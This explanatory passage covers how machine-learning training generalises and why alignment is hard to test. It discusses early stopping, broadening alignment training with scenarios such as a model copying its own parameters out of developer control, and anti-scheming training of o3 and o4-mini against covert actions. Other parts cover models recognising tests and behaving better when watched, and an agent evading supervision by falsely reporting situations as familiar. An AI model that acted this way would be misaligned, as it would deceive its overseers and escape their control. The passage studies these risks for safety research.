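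Regularisation can help in a new situation when it preserves something useful there. Lin and colleagues penalised their Sokoban model for moving away from the original model, which could already follow instructions. This helped with the new action names, but less than varying the names did, and it slightly reduced performance on some other tests.

Early stopping depends on monitoring the right score. The textbook method is to stop when held-out error starts to rise, but Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance outside the training subject can fall and then recover. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its results elsewhere had improved only slightly or worsened. After eight passes, it outperformed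 the original model on code and instruction-following too, and its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Stopping when performance outside mathematics first fell would therefore have produced a worse model.

Repetition improved the science score, even though it would be expected to encourage memorising. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, never reduced it, and made sixteen passes. The mathematics scores then fell too, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem.

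Such a test would not have caught another effect of the same training, which made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, sometimes after it had reasoned that the request was "for educational purposes". Early stopping is a better remedy for reward over-optimisation, as long as somebody tracks a more reliable score than the one used in training.

### Training on more kinds of decision

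All these experiments concern skill. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a proposal from January 2026, applies the same idea to conduct. It argues that developers shouldn't just train a model to be helpful and harmless on small tasks and hope that this extends to decisions about its own goals or about power.

Under the proposal, developers would put such decisions into the training set. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that a disaster will follow unless the model helps copy its own parameters out of its developer's control. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in ways almost everyone would prefer. Developers would generate many versions of each, varying the setting, length and other details that shouldn't affect the decision. A similar method has worked for robots. The post cites a 2016 project in which varying the wall colours,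 lighting and furniture of a simulated building greatly improved how well a flying robot's training carried over to real buildings.

Its author compares the problem to recognising forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines can recognise one with four if it has learned that tines and a handle make a fork. The author considers it very optimistic to expect good conduct to generalise that well. A six-tined fork is outside the range of the network's training examples in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is outside it in several. The author thinks asking a chatbot to run the world would be something like showing the network the wooden fork.

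The post also describes how the plan could backfire. If most of a system's training rewards seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant, it may decide, if it reasons well, that this conclusion about its goals is wrong. The plan also doesn't directly address a system that has developed hidden aims, and the post reports no experiment.

Readers raised several objections. One reader asked which dimensions a developer is supposed to broaden. Tines are easy to count, but nobody has a good list of the ways two pieces of text can differ, and there may be thousands. The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. To double the range covered in each of ten dimensions while keeping the examples equally dense, a developer needs 2^10, or 1,024, times as many.

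Another reader asked why we wouldn't use a process directly if it can already produce good decisions for strange situations. The author replied that a trained model is cheaper to run and may disregard its training less easily than its instructions. A third, more worrying objection was that, as one reader understood it, Anthropic had already tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model had become more likely to notice when it was being tested. The author called this really bad news, and thought more varied examples might help but wasn't sure how much.

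In an experiment published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

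Covert actions thus became roughly thirty times rarer in situations the models had not trained on, so the training transferred far better than it did for Xi's agents. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking.

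### Why held-out testing is weaker here

Held-out testing lets developers detect overfitting that the other cures failed to prevent. It relies on test examples from the same source as the cases the system will face, and nobody can supply those for next year's uses. The system may even change the cases it will face. CeSIA gives the example of a recommender that gradually shifts its users' tastes. The bound on error in new conditions by Ben-David and colleagues has three terms, and a good held-out score lowers only the first.

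Rare failures are a problem even when the conditions stay the same. If a system fails with probability p on each use, its chance of passing N independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% only when p is more than about 3/N. After 10,000 tests without a failure, p could still be about 0.03%, which would mean about 30,000 failures a day in a system used 100 million times a day. A failure that happens once in a million uses would occur about 100 times a day in that system, but 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of including one.

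A test also loses its value if the model can recognise it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues took 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well be better at this.

Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real cases, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Then

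measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b.

With b = 5% and r = 90%, testers would measure 0.5%. More tests would only make them more certain of the wrong figure. A contaminated benchmark also overstates how good a model is, but new questions fix that. New questions won't help here if they still look like a test, as scenarios about stealing parameters or seizing power tend to.

### Noticing the unfamiliar and acting cautiously

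A developer who can't cover every situation in training could instead try to build a system that notices when a situation is unfamiliar and then asks for help, stops, or does something safe. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop might later find a vase there. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant, so the robot can't find out which is true by analysing that data better, but it could quickly find out by asking a person.

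Some theory supports having an agent ask for help. Most learning algorithms with guarantees work by trying everything, which is unacceptable when one mistake can be fatal. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor, do about as well as the mentor in the long run, and need to ask less and less often.

Simple versions also work in practice. In one set of experiments, researchers added an instruction to the prompt telling language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so whenever they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the agents' safety rose by 0.4 and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

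The hard part is detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, sophisticated detectors of unusual inputs did worse than a crude rule that had the agent ask for help if it spent a long time on a level without finishing. A level with the coin in a new place looks almost the same as any other. The crude rule works only because a CoinRun agent that has gone wrong can wait around without doing harm. It would not stop an agent from sending a wrong payment, because that agent would finish before the rule applied.

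A model's confidence is not a reliable warning either. Shen and colleagues tested their detectors on topics left out of training, and the detectors were nearly certain of 99.4% of their predictions. Only 69% of those confident predictions were right, and the detectors labelled 60.4% of the human-written texts as AI-written with near certainty. People who checked only the uncertain predictions would have checked almost none. Adapting the detectors with ten labelled examples of each kind from the new topic, and combining the adapted and original versions, raised the share of AI-written texts they caught from 59% to 69%, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. This requires someone to notice that the topic is new and label the examples.

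Caution also causes problems that a prompt can't fix. People may answer too slowly, or there may be too few of them to supervise millions of agents, and sometimes doing nothing is the dangerous choice. The method also depends on the system wanting help. An agent that is unsure what its developers intend has a reason to ask, but one that understands their intentions and has other aims would not be uncertain, and it could avoid supervision by reporting that everything looked familiar.
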